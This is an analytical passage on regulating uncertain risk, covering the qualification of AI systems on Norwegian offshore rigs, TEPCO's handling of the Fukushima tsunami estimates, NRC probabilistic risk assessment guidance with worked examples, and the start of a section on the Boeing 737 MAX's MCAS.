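Havtil had been publishing articles and studies about AI for some time, but found that they did not always reach the people who needed them. On 21 May 2025, it wrote directly to operators, rig owners and onshore plants. The letter, *Informasjon om oppfølging av kunstig intelligens (KI)* (2025), created no new requirements. In it, Havtil explained how the existing regulations apply to AI and stated that the precautionary principle must apply because the knowledge is weak and the uncertainty high.

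The main requirement is technology qualification, under section 9 of the Facilities Regulations. A company that uses new technology must draw up criteria for developing, testing and using it that represent the conditions of actual use. The regulator's guidance recommends the procedure DNV-RP-A203. Broadly, the company specifies what the technology must do, divides it into parts, and identifies which parts are new or uncertain. It then works out how those parts could fail and gathers evidence until it can show that they meet the criteria.

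Markussen and colleagues consider this procedure insufficient for AI because DNV wrote it mainly for physical components, so it contains little guidance on software. They add that a new system can change which barriers a platform needs. If AI makes a process too fast or complex for an operator to shut down in time, the company may need an automatic shutdown with new sensors, even if the AI meets its own criteria. DNV has an interest in recommending more assurance services, because it sells them and has since published a procedure for AI, but here it was pointing out the limits of one of its own best-known procedures.

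Some AI systems also give different answers to the same input. Engineers normally check a software update by repeating old tests and looking for changed results. With such a system, a changed result may be an error caused by the update or just the system's ordinary variation.

### A kick alarm under the rules

A kick (an inflow of fluid) can lead to a blowout if the crew do not stop it. Bergh's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety* describes a hypothetical AI system that detects kicks and responds with a series of commands. In this example, the system fails to recognise the combination of measurements that indicates a kick because its training data contained too few unusual cases.

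Suppose a company wants a more limited version that only sounds an alarm and leaves the driller to close the well. The table shows how the company might apply the main rules in Havtil's letter. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Rule | What Havtil expects for AI | What the company writes for its kick alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification | Test criteria that represent actual use and cover failures and accidents as well as normal operation | The alarm must catch 95% of test kicks within two minutes, including slow kicks and kicks during a sensor fault |
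| Barriers | The same reliability and independence as for any other barrier | The existing alarms stay in place with their own sensors, and the driller can close the well without the AI system |
| Documentation | Records of the data, training, testing and validation, available to Havtil | The supplier identifies the model version and needs written consent to change it |
| Monitoring | Users can supervise and control the system at all times, with enough staff and training | The screen shows when measurements differ from the training data, and drillers practise with missed and false alarms |
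| Maintenance | A programme to find and correct errors and biases throughout the system's life | The well control manager repeats the tests after every model change and before every new well |

Qualification is likely to take the most work. Companies have plenty of data from normal drilling but little from kicks, so the company will have to simulate many of its test cases. It must then show that the simulated kicks resemble real ones, because the alarm may have learned patterns that occur only in the simulator.

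The AI alarm is not independent of the existing alarm if both read the same flow meter, because a fault in the meter can silence both. Markussen and colleagues add that a manual override is not independent if it runs on the same hardware as the AI. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a design for ships taking on hydrogen fuel. AI forecasts how leaking gas will spread so that operators can act early, and a conventional system shuts down the fuelling automatically if the gas reaches a flammable concentration, whatever the AI predicts. The shutdown protects the ship from errors in the model, but it may not protect against a faulty gas sensor, because both systems can use the same sensors.

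The company in the example also needs an action for when the alarm fails a test. It decides that if the alarm catches fewer than 95% of the test kicks, the well control manager must switch it off and the crew will rely on the existing alarms. The uncertainty about the model now meets the working test for formal treatment. But the company chose the 95% itself, because Havtil's letter gave no figure. Another company could choose 80% and claim to have followed the same rule.

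### What "90%" means

Lootz and colleagues report that many models show an accuracy of 70%, 80% or 90% in testing. Even 90% would be a low figure for a safety barrier. If a barrier works in 90% of the cases where it is needed, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is

PFD = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

so it fails one time in ten. On a rig with two kicks a year, it would miss one about every five years.

The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For functions that are rarely needed, SIL 1, the lowest level, covers an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of at least 0.01 but below 0.1. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4. A barrier that fails exactly one time in ten therefore falls just short of SIL 1.

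Accuracy in testing is a different quantity, because it counts all correct answers, including the times when nothing happened and the system gave no alarm. Suppose the company tests three alarms on 1,000 recorded periods of drilling, 20 of which contain a kick.

| Alarm | Kicks caught, of 20 | Correctly quiet, of 980 | Accuracy | Share of kicks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 882 | 90% | 10% |
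| B | 10 | 890 | 90% | 50% |
| C, which never sounds | 0 | 980 | 98% | 100% |

The alarm that never sounds has the highest accuracy. Alarms A and B are equally accurate, but B misses five times as many kicks. However, A sounds 98 times when there is no kick and only 18 times when there is one. Drillers who learn that five out of six alarms are false may start to ignore them.

The result for A is also uncertain. A caught 18 of 20 kicks, so the 95% confidence interval for the share it misses runs from about 1% to 32%. To show with 95% confidence that an alarm misses fewer than one kick in ten, the company would need 29 test kicks without a miss.

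The alarm is also only one part of the barrier. If A catches 90% of kicks, the driller responds correctly to 90% of its alarms, and the valves that close the well work 99% of the time, the whole barrier works in

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80

or about 80% of cases, assuming that the three are independent. Its PFD is then about 0.2, twice that of the alarm.

Good test results alone would not qualify a learned model for a safety integrity level, because engineers have no agreed method for calculating how likely software is to fail, as Markussen and colleagues explain. The standards instead set such strict requirements for how developers specify, write and check software that engineers treat its failures as negligible compared with hardware failures. A company would have to show that a learned model meets these requirements, so Markussen and colleagues don't expect AI in safety functions in the near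 future.

They do expect AI in the systems that control drilling and lifting. Developers of these control systems face looser requirements, because the industry assumes that control systems will sometimes fail and relies on independent barriers to limit the harm. The standards restrict how much credit a company can claim in such a case. It must assume that an ordinary control system will have a dangerous undetected fault more than once in ten years. If the barrier depends on a person to activate it, the company should assume that it reduces the risk by a factor of ten at most. Even with the most favourable values, the frequency of an accident is

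0.1 faults a year × 0.1 = 0.01 accidents a year

In the previous section's crane example, the company's limit for an accident that could kill several people was 0.001 a year. Always having a human in the loop would not be enough to meet that limit, even if the human performed as well as the standards allow. The company would need at least one more independent barrier to reduce the risk by another factor of ten.

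### The case for using it

The chief executive of a major oil company on the Norwegian shelf told an interviewer in 2024 that the biggest risk with AI was not using it. As Lootz and colleagues report it, his argument was mainly that companies that use AI will outcompete those that don't. He also wanted AI to monitor safety barriers, because it could check thousands of conditions that programmers now have to write one by one.

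There is a good safety argument for this. People and conventional alarms miss kicks too, as the crews of Deepwater Horizon had done before the explosion. Suppose that a rig's existing alarms miss 20% of kicks. If the company adds alarm B, which misses half of them, and the misses are independent, the two together miss only

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1

or 10%. An alarm that nobody should rely on alone could therefore halve the number of missed kicks. The benefit would shrink if both alarms used the same sensors, or if the crew paid less attention because they trusted the new one. Markussen and colleagues likewise suggest that AI might one day activate safety functions as an addition to human activation. The argument supports AI as an extra layer, and gives no reason to skip qualification.

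Some of the developers Lootz and colleagues met had a strong knowledge of risk management and major accidents and were eager to qualify their systems. Developers also differed in their views of language models that search a company's documents and write an answer from what they find. Some thought highly of these models, while others strongly opposed using them in high-risk work because a model might invent information or slightly change a safety-critical instruction.

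### Progress and enforcement

In its review of 2025, Havtil wrote that the industry was maturing in its responsible use of AI. It mentioned fruitful discussions but gave no figures. On 12 February 2026, Lootz (2026), in *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, still listed missing risk assessments, AI systems that companies had not qualified, and somewhat unclear plans for maintaining models. Both accounts can be true, since an industry can improve and still have these problems. Havtil could make the trend easier to judge by publishing how many of the AI systems it audits have been qualified.

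The Norwegian regulator's recent orders on automated drilling show how hard the qualification rule can be to enforce, although they do not establish that the systems involved had learned from data. In spring 2022, the regulator audited Askepott, a North Sea drilling rig that used Novos, an automated drilling control system. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Equinor/KCA Deutag Oseberg South/Askepott technology development, implementation and use* lists seven breaches of the regulations, including breaches involving technology qualification, risk assessment, alarms and training. The regulator ordered Equinor to draw up criteria for developing, testing and using Novos, which was then in use on five facilities.

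Three follow-up meetings took place in 2023, and the regulator asked several more times which criteria Equinor was using. It then found that Equinor had installed Novos, or planned to, on more rigs. Offshore reported that in September 2025 Equinor said it had kept the system at a readiness level meaning "ready for first use", so the qualification had not changed since the audit.

Havtil also audited automated drilling at another company, Vår Energi, in December 2025 and issued an order in February 2026, according to Havtil's *Vår Energi risk assessment and qualification of automated drilling operations* (2026). Havtil has found the problem outside automation too. Its investigation of an incident at the Troll field found that Equinor had assessed well barriers with technology not qualified for the purpose, according to Offshore's *Equinor ordered to address well control measures following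 North Sea Troll incident*.

Havtil called the wider use of Novos a serious breach and issued a second order on 19 December 2025, three and a half years after the first. The 2022 order required Equinor to write criteria but did not stop it from installing the system elsewhere in the meantime. The new order gave Equinor until 1 June 2026 to comply and required it to show that Novos could meet the requirements before using it on any more facilities.

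## Nuclear power from the Fukushima tsunami estimate to rules for uncertain risk figures

Equinor kept installing Novos while its qualification was still unresolved. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) left a more dangerous question open at Fukushima Daiichi, its nuclear power station on Japan's north-east coast. In 2008, its engineers calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where the reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres high. TEPCO asked outside experts to study the matter and did nothing to protect the plant in the meantime. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami with waves as high as 14 metres. The reactors lost their cooling, and three of them melted down.

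The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has written rules for acting on uncertain risk figures. They address the problem TEPCO faced in 2008 of deciding what to do about an estimate that might be wrong, although they would not have predicted the tsunami.

### Where the 15.7 metres came from

A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of conditions it must be able to withstand. *Observations and Proposals Regarding Problems Identified through Investigations and Inquiries to Date*, a chapter of the interim report by the Japanese government's Investigation Committee (2011), traces how Fukushima Daiichi's design basis changed. The government licensed the plant between 1966 and 1972 for a tsunami of 3.122 metres, which took account of the waves from the 1960 Chile earthquake. The emergency seawater pumps for Units 1 to 4 stood at 4 metres, so a higher wave would stop the seawater cooling. A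 wave above 10 metres would also disable the emergency diesel generators and the direct-current power supply.

In 2002, TEPCO applied a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. It gave a height of 5.7 metres, or 6.1 metres in a later recalculation, and TEPCO raised the pumps. The method used only past tsunamis with reliable records, which go back 300 or 400 years. If a very large tsunami strikes a coast once in 1,000 years on average, the probability that 350 years of records contain none is

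(1 − 1/1,000)³⁵⁰ ≈ 0.70

The engineers who drew up the method, six years before TEPCO's estimate, had discussed waves higher than it would predict. But they left this known uncertainty out of the method and did not write down the method's limitations. The Investigation Committee thought a written warning might have led the authorities to take more care over tsunamis when they later revised their guide to earthquake design.

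Also in 2002, according to a TEPCO summary of its tsunami studies, the government's earthquake research headquarters said that an earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the ocean trench between Sanriku and Boso, including off Fukushima. When TEPCO's engineers estimated the resulting tsunami in 2008, they had no model of such an earthquake off Fukushima, so they used one of an earthquake off the Sanriku coast to the north. According to Japan Press Weekly (2011), they calculated that a magnitude 8.3 earthquake would produce waves of 8.4 to 15.7 metres at Fukushima Daiichi and the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant. (The newspaper dates the Sanriku earthquake to 1986, apparently a misprint for 1896.) A separate calculation, using a published model of the Jogan tsunami of 869, gave waves of more than 9 metres.

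| Height | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 3.122 m | Tsunami in the original design basis |
| 4 m | Original level of the emergency seawater pumps |
| 5.7 m, later 6.1 m | TEPCO's estimate under the 2002 method |
| More than 9 m | TEPCO's 2008 estimate from the Jogan model |
| 10 m | Ground level of the reactor and turbine buildings |
| Up to 15.7 m | TEPCO's 2008 estimate from the Sanriku model |
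| Up to about 14 m | The tsunami of 11 March 2011 |

Even the lower of the two 2008 results was about three metres above the wave TEPCO had prepared the pumps for, so TEPCO had a reason to protect its seawater cooling even if it rejected the 15.7-metre result.

### Why TEPCO waited

TEPCO had scientific objections to both results. It called the higher one a "virtual figure" because its model was for a different part of the coast, and it pointed out that researchers had not agreed on a model of the Jogan tsunami. Both objections were fair, but neither showed that the plant was safe.

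TEPCO officials told reporters in August 2011 that Sakae Muto, then a senior manager in the nuclear division, had learned of the higher result in June 2008. He approved a plan to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to review its method. TEPCO says it made the request in June 2009. That month, a tsunami expert from a government institute asked a regulatory panel why it had not considered the Jogan tsunami at all.

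TEPCO also looked for sand and mud that the Jogan tsunami might have left. TEPCO (2011) records that the survey found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture, and that the company explained its studies to the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), Japan's nuclear regulator at the time, four days before the March 2011 tsunami.

A survey and an expert review are sensible ways to reduce epistemic uncertainty. But judged by the working test, the referral had no criterion for how strong the evidence had to be before TEPCO would protect the plant, and it required no action except more research. A temporary measure, such as putting batteries and a generator on higher ground, would have been useful whatever the experts decided.

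The Investigation Committee found reasons for the lack of preparation beyond the tsunami estimate. One TEPCO official said that if the company began to assume natural disasters outside the design basis, "there'd be no end to it". When Japan began planning for severe accidents in 1992, the ministry in charge had intended to include fires and earthquakes, but the measures that followed were voluntary and covered only internal events, such as equipment failure and human error. A provisional calculation put the frequency of core damage at one in a million per reactor per year. At that rate, 50 reactors would average one such accident every 20,000 years.

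Another reason the government left the measures voluntary was that it had argued in court that the existing rules were sufficient, and stricter ones might have looked like an admission that they were not. According to TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), the company's staff feared that if they announced a new risk, regulators and local communities would demand excessive measures and perhaps long shutdowns. International House of Japan (2026) cites American reviews that also blamed a weak safety culture.

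### What the courts decided

Prosecutors twice declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel forced a trial of Muto, former vice president Ichiro Takekuro and former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata. The three men argued that the information was unreliable and that they thought the responsible staff were dealing with it. TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster* quotes Takekuro: "It is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure." The court acquitted all three in 2019 because it did not consider the tsunami predictable enough. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals in March 2025.

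In 2022, a court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO 13 trillion yen in a civil case brought by shareholders. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports that the Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling on 6 June 2025, finding that the executives could not reasonably have predicted such a large tsunami.

Evacuees have mostly won money from TEPCO but lost against the state. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the government was not liable, and later courts have followed it. In one of these cases, the judge said a higher seawall based on the estimates of the time would not have kept the water out (TRT World, *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*). On 22 January 2026, the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more group lawsuits. In September 2026, the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to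 some of 221 plaintiffs, who had asked for 2.9 billion (张, 2026, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*). Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for damage whether or not it was at fault, so these awards are consistent with the acquittals.

A seawall built for a magnitude 8.3 earthquake might well have failed in 2011, because the earthquake that year released about 11 times as much energy. But a wall was only one option, and watertight doors or generators on higher ground would have depended less on the exact height of the wave.

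The courts were also deciding whether to hold individuals or the state responsible for failing to foresee or prevent a disaster. A safety manager can act on much weaker evidence than a court needs to assign that responsibility.

### Three kinds of uncertainty in a risk assessment

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) starts with events that could lead to an accident and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Suppose that a reactor loses its connection to the electricity grid once every 25 years. In one case in 1,000, the emergency generators all fail, and in one in ten of those cases the crew cannot restore power before the fuel overheats. This sequence damages the reactor core

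0.04 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.000004 times a year

or once in 250,000 years. A full PRA adds up a large number of such sequences to get the plant's core damage frequency.

The NRC's guidance on the uncertainty in these figures, NUREG-1855, divides epistemic uncertainty into three kinds. The current edition is *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017).

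- **Parameter uncertainty** is about the values in the model. The generators might fail in one case in 300 rather than one in 1,000.
- **Model uncertainty** is about whether the model describes the plant and its surroundings correctly.
- **Completeness uncertainty** is about what the model leaves out. The NRC's 2008 draft included both phenomena that nobody has recognised and factors that analysts know about but have no agreed method for handling.

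TEPCO's disagreement was mostly about the model, since it did not know whether a Sanriku-type earthquake could happen off Fukushima. A PRA can include both possibilities and give each a weight. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure that such an earthquake could not happen there, but thought that if it could, it would happen once in 500 years and flood the plant. The frequency of flooding would then be

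0.1 × 1/500 = 0.0002 a year

or 200 times the one in a million that Japan had calculated for core damage. To get down to one in a million, the analyst would have to be 99.95% sure that the earthquake was impossible. These numbers are invented, but they show why an estimate can justify action even if it is probably wrong. TEPCO had some experience with this kind of analysis, having reported in 2006 on a trial of a probabilistic tsunami method that used its Fukushima sites as the example.

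### Two valves and one unknown number

Parameter uncertainty can also change a result in a way that is easy to miss. Suppose a cooling system has two identical valves and needs only one to open. The best estimate of the probability that a valve fails to open is 0.001, so the probability that both fail seems to be 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

That would be correct if the analyst knew that the probability was 0.001. But suppose that it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.002, depending on which of two factories made the valves. The average is still 0.001, and the average probability that both fail is

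0.5 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.002² = 0.000002

or two in a million. The valves may fail independently of each other, but if the analyst is wrong about one, the analyst is wrong about both. Analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation.

PRAs often describe an uncertain failure probability with a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Its spread is given by an error factor, the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. With a mean of 0.001 and an error factor of 10, the median is about 0.00038 and the 95th percentile about 0.0038. The standard deviation σ of the logarithm of the probability follows from the error factor:

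σ = ln(10) / 1.645 ≈ 1.40

The average of the squared probability is then

E[p²] = (E[p])² × exp(σ²) = 0.001² × exp(1.96) ≈ 0.0000071

So both valves fail with a probability of about 7.1 in a million. Multiplying the two averages gives an answer seven times too low.

The valves may also fail for the same physical reason, such as corrosion or a mistake by the mechanic who serviced both. This is a common-cause failure. One way to model it is with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that also affect its twin. If that share is 5%, shared causes alone make both valves fail with probability

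0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

or 50 in a million. With the failures that happen separately, the total is about 56 in a million. Better data on a valve can reduce the shared ignorance, but a common cause remains until someone changes the valves or the way they are maintained.

### How the NRC uses an uncertain figure

Regulatory Guide 1.174 covers requests by US plants to change their licensing basis. The NRC has revised it twice since 2010, first as *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2011) and again in 2018. Its numerical guidelines depend on how much a change would raise the core damage frequency.

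| Increase per reactor-year | The NRC's normal response |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the request, unless the plant's total may be well above 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Considers the request if the plant's total is below 1 in 10,000 |
| More than 1 in 100,000 | Does not normally consider the request |

The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter. Plants compare the mean of their estimate with these limits, so they have to average over the uncertainty. The guide also describes the limits as approximate and calls for closer scrutiny as a result approaches a limit.

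Suppose a plant has a pump that would cool the reactor if both valves stayed shut, and the operator asks to remove the pump. The plant needs the valves once every five years. If the pump almost always works, removing it raises the core damage frequency by about 0.2 per year times the probability that both valves stay shut.

| What the analyst includes | Both valves fail | Increase per year | Band |
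|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent valves with a known failure probability | 1 in a million | 0.0000002 | Lowest |
| The same valves with one uncertain failure probability | 7.1 in a million | 0.0000014 | Middle |
| Uncertainty and a 5% share of common-cause failures | 56 in a million | 0.000011 | Highest |

The same request falls into a different band each time, even though the average failure probability of a valve stays at 0.001. An analyst who leaves out the valves' shared uncertainty and shared causes of failure would make an unacceptable change look negligible.

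An acceptable risk figure is not enough for approval. The change must also comply with existing regulations or come with an exemption request, and it must keep enough safety margin. The plant must monitor the results afterwards and maintain its defence in depth, which means several independent layers of protection. Even if the valves had an acceptable risk figure, without the pump the plant would depend on two copies of one component.

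Under the working test, this is close to a complete treatment. The operator is responsible for the analysis, the limits are written down, a result that exceeds them has a consequence, and monitoring can reopen the question. The NRC's 2009 edition of NUREG-1855 recommended monitoring, feedback and corrective action also for completeness uncertainty, according to the abstract in EverySpec's *NUREG 1855* (2009). Plants can therefore start to manage what a model leaves out before they can calculate it.

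Defence in depth is harder to turn into a criterion. The NRC rewrote that part of the guide more precisely in 2018 so that people would interpret it consistently. The revised guide asks, for example, whether a change keeps a reasonable balance between the layers and whether it protects against common-cause failures. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the US industry, objected in published comments that such factors could be too prescriptive, and pointed out that the commissioners had decided in 2016 against formal, agency-wide criteria for adequate defence in depth. The disagreement was over whether to keep flexibility or write a rule that an inspector can apply, which is much the same choice as in Norway, where the regulator left "substantial uncertainty" undefined.

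### When one wave reaches every layer

TEPCO lists five layers of defence in depth: preventing faults, stopping a fault from becoming an accident, preventing core damage, limiting its effects, and responding outside the plant. Suppose each layer fails one time in ten when needed. If the layers are independent, all five fail together in

0.1⁵ = 0.00001

or one case in 100,000. But if a flood that comes once in 1,000 years defeats all five, they fail together at least once in 1,000 years, however reliable each of them is on its own.

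Fukushima Daiichi had several layers of protection that shared a weakness. According to the Investigation Committee, a reactor that lost power was supposed to draw it from the one beside it, but the tsunami struck both. The plant's mobile phones relied on equipment with about three hours of battery power, because the planners had assumed the electricity would return within an hour.

The emergency centre was only 5 kilometres from the plant and had no filters against radioactive material. A government ministry had called for such protection in February 2009, but nobody had installed it, and the staff had to leave on 14 March. Four of the five hospitals chosen to treat the first radiation casualties were inside the area that the government evacuated.

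### Portable equipment for unlisted scenarios

No calculation can include a scenario that nobody has listed. An analyst can add an allowance for it, as Kaplan and Garrick proposed, but engineers cannot work out from the allowance what to build. After Fukushima, the NRC started from a consequence that many different events could have, the loss of a plant's power and cooling. A crew could use the same generators and pumps after any of these events.

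In March 2012, the NRC ordered US plants to prepare for losing all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water at every reactor on a site at once. The industry meets the order with a strategy called FLEX. A crew first relies on installed equipment, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps, and then connects portable pumps and generators. The plant stores this portable equipment where the expected hazards should not destroy it, and generally keeps one more set than it has reactors. Finally, more equipment arrives from national centres in Memphis and Phoenix.

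The NRC considered these measures necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to show that their benefits exceeded their costs. It also did not need to know how often the unlisted events would happen. If they happen *f* times a year and the equipment saves the core in 60% of cases, core damage from them falls to

0.4 × *f*

whatever *f* is. That 60% is invented, and the real figure would depend on how much time the crew had and whether the event had also blocked the roads. FLEX covers only part of the completeness gap, because it helps with scenarios that end in a loss of power or cooling. It does little about a sudden rupture that releases radioactive material before anyone can connect a pump.

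The US already had a similar requirement. After the terrorist attacks of 2001, the NRC made plants prepare to cool their fuel even if a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the site. TEPCO later regretted not learning from this rule.

Plants also need staff who know that using the equipment is their job. TEPCO had put fire engines at all its nuclear plants by February 2008, after an earthquake caused a fire at one of them. Some employees knew that the engines could also pump water into a reactor, but this was not part of the accident plan. According to the Investigation Committee, at about 17:12 on 11 March the site superintendent told staff to consider doing this, but none of the section chiefs thought the instruction was meant for their own team. In the early stages, no TEPCO employee on site could operate the engines, which contractors normally drove. Water started to flow about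 11 hours after the instruction.

In 2019, the NRC turned its order into a permanent rule. By three votes to two, the commissioners removed a proposed requirement for all plants to protect this equipment against the flood and earthquake levels found in newer hazard studies. The NRC deals with those levels plant by plant instead. A new estimate can therefore still be higher than the one a plant prepared for, and someone then has to decide how to respond.

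### Criticism of PRA, and the replies

The most serious objection is that an incomplete list of causes makes the risk estimate too low. Everett and Dezfuli's *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2018) argues that a PRA treats its list of causes as complete, although the known causes may be a small fraction of the total, especially for a new system. Dezfuli works at NASA, which must estimate the risk of losing a crew in spacecraft that have hardly flown.

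Their solution is to combine the listed causes with beliefs about the whole system, using evidence such as the record of similar systems. Suppose the known causes of a spacecraft failure add up to a probability of one in 1,000, and the record of earlier spacecraft suggests that the causes analysts find usually account for a quarter of the risk. The estimate should then be about four in 1,000. This corrects the total in the right direction, but it depends heavily on the choice of similar systems and does not identify the missing causes.

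Critics can also cite the accident record. By the end of 2011, commercial power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had three major accidents that damaged a core: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is one accident in about 4,800 reactor-years. Because there were only three accidents, the 95% interval is wide, from about one in 23,000 to one in 1,700, but even its lower end is more than 40 times the one in a million calculated in Japan.

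Defenders of PRA reply that this average combines very different reactors. Chernobyl's design was unlike those in Japan or the US, and operators changed their plants after each accident, so the average is a poor guide to a particular plant's risk. This is a good reply for a well-studied plant, but it does not justify the Japanese figure, which barely accounted for tsunamis because the work behind it had concentrated on internal events.

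Another reply is that a PRA can be useful even when its total risk estimate is wrong. The first large PRA, the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, found that small leaks and operator errors contributed much of the risk, at a time when designers were more concerned with large pipe breaks. Four years later, a small leak and operator errors led to the accident at Three Mile Island. PRA can also strengthen defence in depth by showing which layer a plant depends on most.

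That seems to me the wrong place to rely on a single number, and Regulatory Guide 1.174 avoids doing so. A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is better at comparing two designs of one plant than at estimating the plant's total risk, because many of the scenarios it omits affect both designs equally and cancel out. Omitted scenarios do not cancel out if the design change introduces a new way to fail, as adding a learned system may well do.

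### What carries over to learned systems

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US published a joint paper on AI (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). They intended it as a set of principles and stated that it was neither a requirement nor guidance, so no plant can breach it. The 27-page paper covers how to manage an AI system according to its autonomy and the consequences of its failure (Nuclear Engineering International, *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*). A later briefing by the regulators, published by WINS (2024), lists the use of existing safety engineering principles among its main subjects.

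The paper also discusses the quality of training data and, in words quoted by NucNet, the "right balance of trust" between operators and AI. ExecutiveGov's *Data Integrity Key to AI Systems in Nuclear Industry, Regulatory Agencies Say* says the quality of training data must be managed throughout the system's life.

Regulators were still examining their own rules. The NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* describes a meeting on how well existing regulations apply to AI, held to prepare for future safety reviews. In April 2026, the NRC's page on its work with outside organisations, which by then used the abbreviation "SI", still featured the 2024 paper and described the aim of this work as more consistent regulation between countries.

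An engineer who wants to put a learned system into a PRA would have trouble finding the numbers. The NRC's risk assessment handbook contains methods for estimating common-cause failures, including the beta factor. Analysts can use them for valves and pumps because plants have recorded how these components fail over many years. For a learned system, they would need at least the following:

- how often the current version fails in the conditions where the plant will use it, including rare ones
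- how often two learned systems fail on the same input
- how often operators notice a wrong answer in time
- how the failure rate changes after retraining or as the plant ages

The second item matters most if a plant wants to use one model to check another. Two copies of the same network give no protection against an error in the network, because both will make it. Two separately trained networks may do better, but they can share training data and therefore make some of the same errors. Suppose each misses 10 of 1,000 test images of cracked pipes, and six of the missed images are the same. Then 0.6% of the images are missed by both networks. An analyst who assumed the errors were independent would expect 0.01%, which is too low by a factor of 60.

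The calculation for the valves also stops working when ignorance is great enough. Suppose an analyst again gives a mean failure probability of 0.001 but is so unsure that the error factor is 100 instead of 10. Then σ is about 2.8, and the formula gives

0.001² × exp(7.84) ≈ 0.0025

as the probability that both systems fail. This is impossible, because it is higher than the 0.001 probability that either one of them fails. The lognormal distribution allows probabilities above 1, which does no harm with a modest error factor but can produce nonsense with a very large one. The analyst would need a distribution that stops at 1, and would probably find that the answer depended mainly on its shape. At that point more arithmetic is of little help.

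Retraining is also hard to assess under Regulatory Guide 1.174, which was written for occasional changes to a plant. The joint paper lists as a possible benefit that AI "could also be dynamically retrained", as quoted in World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector*. If monthly updates each raised the core damage frequency by 0.9 in a million, each would fall into the lowest band, but the total increase after a year would be 10.8 in a million, which is in the highest. The guide tells plants to track the combined effect of their changes, but for a learned system they would need to measure the effect of each version.

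A plant can avoid some of these problems by assuming the worst. Suppose it wants a learned model to decide when to service a backup pump. Accidents that need the pump happen once in 10,000 years, and with the present schedule the pump fails in 0.2% of cases. The plant sets a maximum time between services that the model cannot extend. Even if the model always waited that long, the pump would fail in no more than 1% of cases. The largest increase in core damage frequency is then

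0.0001 × (0.01 − 0.002) = 0.0000008 a year

which is below one in a million. The plant has not had to estimate how often the model is wrong. If the model instead controlled whether the pump started, the worst case would be that it never did, and the increase would be about 0.0001 a year, 100 times the limit. The plant would need either strong evidence about the model or another way to start the pump.

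This approach fits the regulators' emphasis on consequences and autonomy, and it works for any version of the model. But it assumes that the analyst has thought of everything the model can affect. For example, a model that ordered too much maintenance could wear out the pump or give mechanics more chances to damage it.

The layers most likely to help are those that do not depend on the model's output. One is a conventional shutdown system, like the one designed for ships taking on hydrogen fuel. Another is a portable pump, which can cool a reactor whether a flood or a software error disabled the installed pumps. These layers lose much of their value if the same model's output also indicates that the reactor is safe, because the crew may then connect the pump too late.

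## The Boeing 737 MAX and safety management in aviation

Boeing's 737 MAX, like a reactor that relies on portable pumps, depended on its crew to respond in time, but the pilots had to act much faster. Boeing's engineers assumed that if a new flight-control function pushed the aircraft's nose down by mistake, the pilots would recognise the problem and stop it within about four seconds. The crews of Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 could not do so. Their aircraft crashed on 29 October 2018 and 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

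Boeing had known since 2012 that a pilot might take more than ten seconds to respond. The main source on this is the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic majority staff after an 18-month investigation. The staff judged both Boeing and the FAA harshly, but they quoted Boeing's internal records at length. They also drew on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and on the Joint Authorities Technical Review of 2019, in which aviation authorities from several countries examined the aircraft's certification.

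### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit further forward. This made the nose tend to rise too easily when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, was already high. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowered the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. This made the MAX handle more like the previous model.

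The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If that sensor wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS would lower the nose. Each time the pilots corrected this, MCAS could lower the nose again, until they switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser. The sensors stick out near the nose, where birds and boarding bridges can damage them. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases of such damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s.

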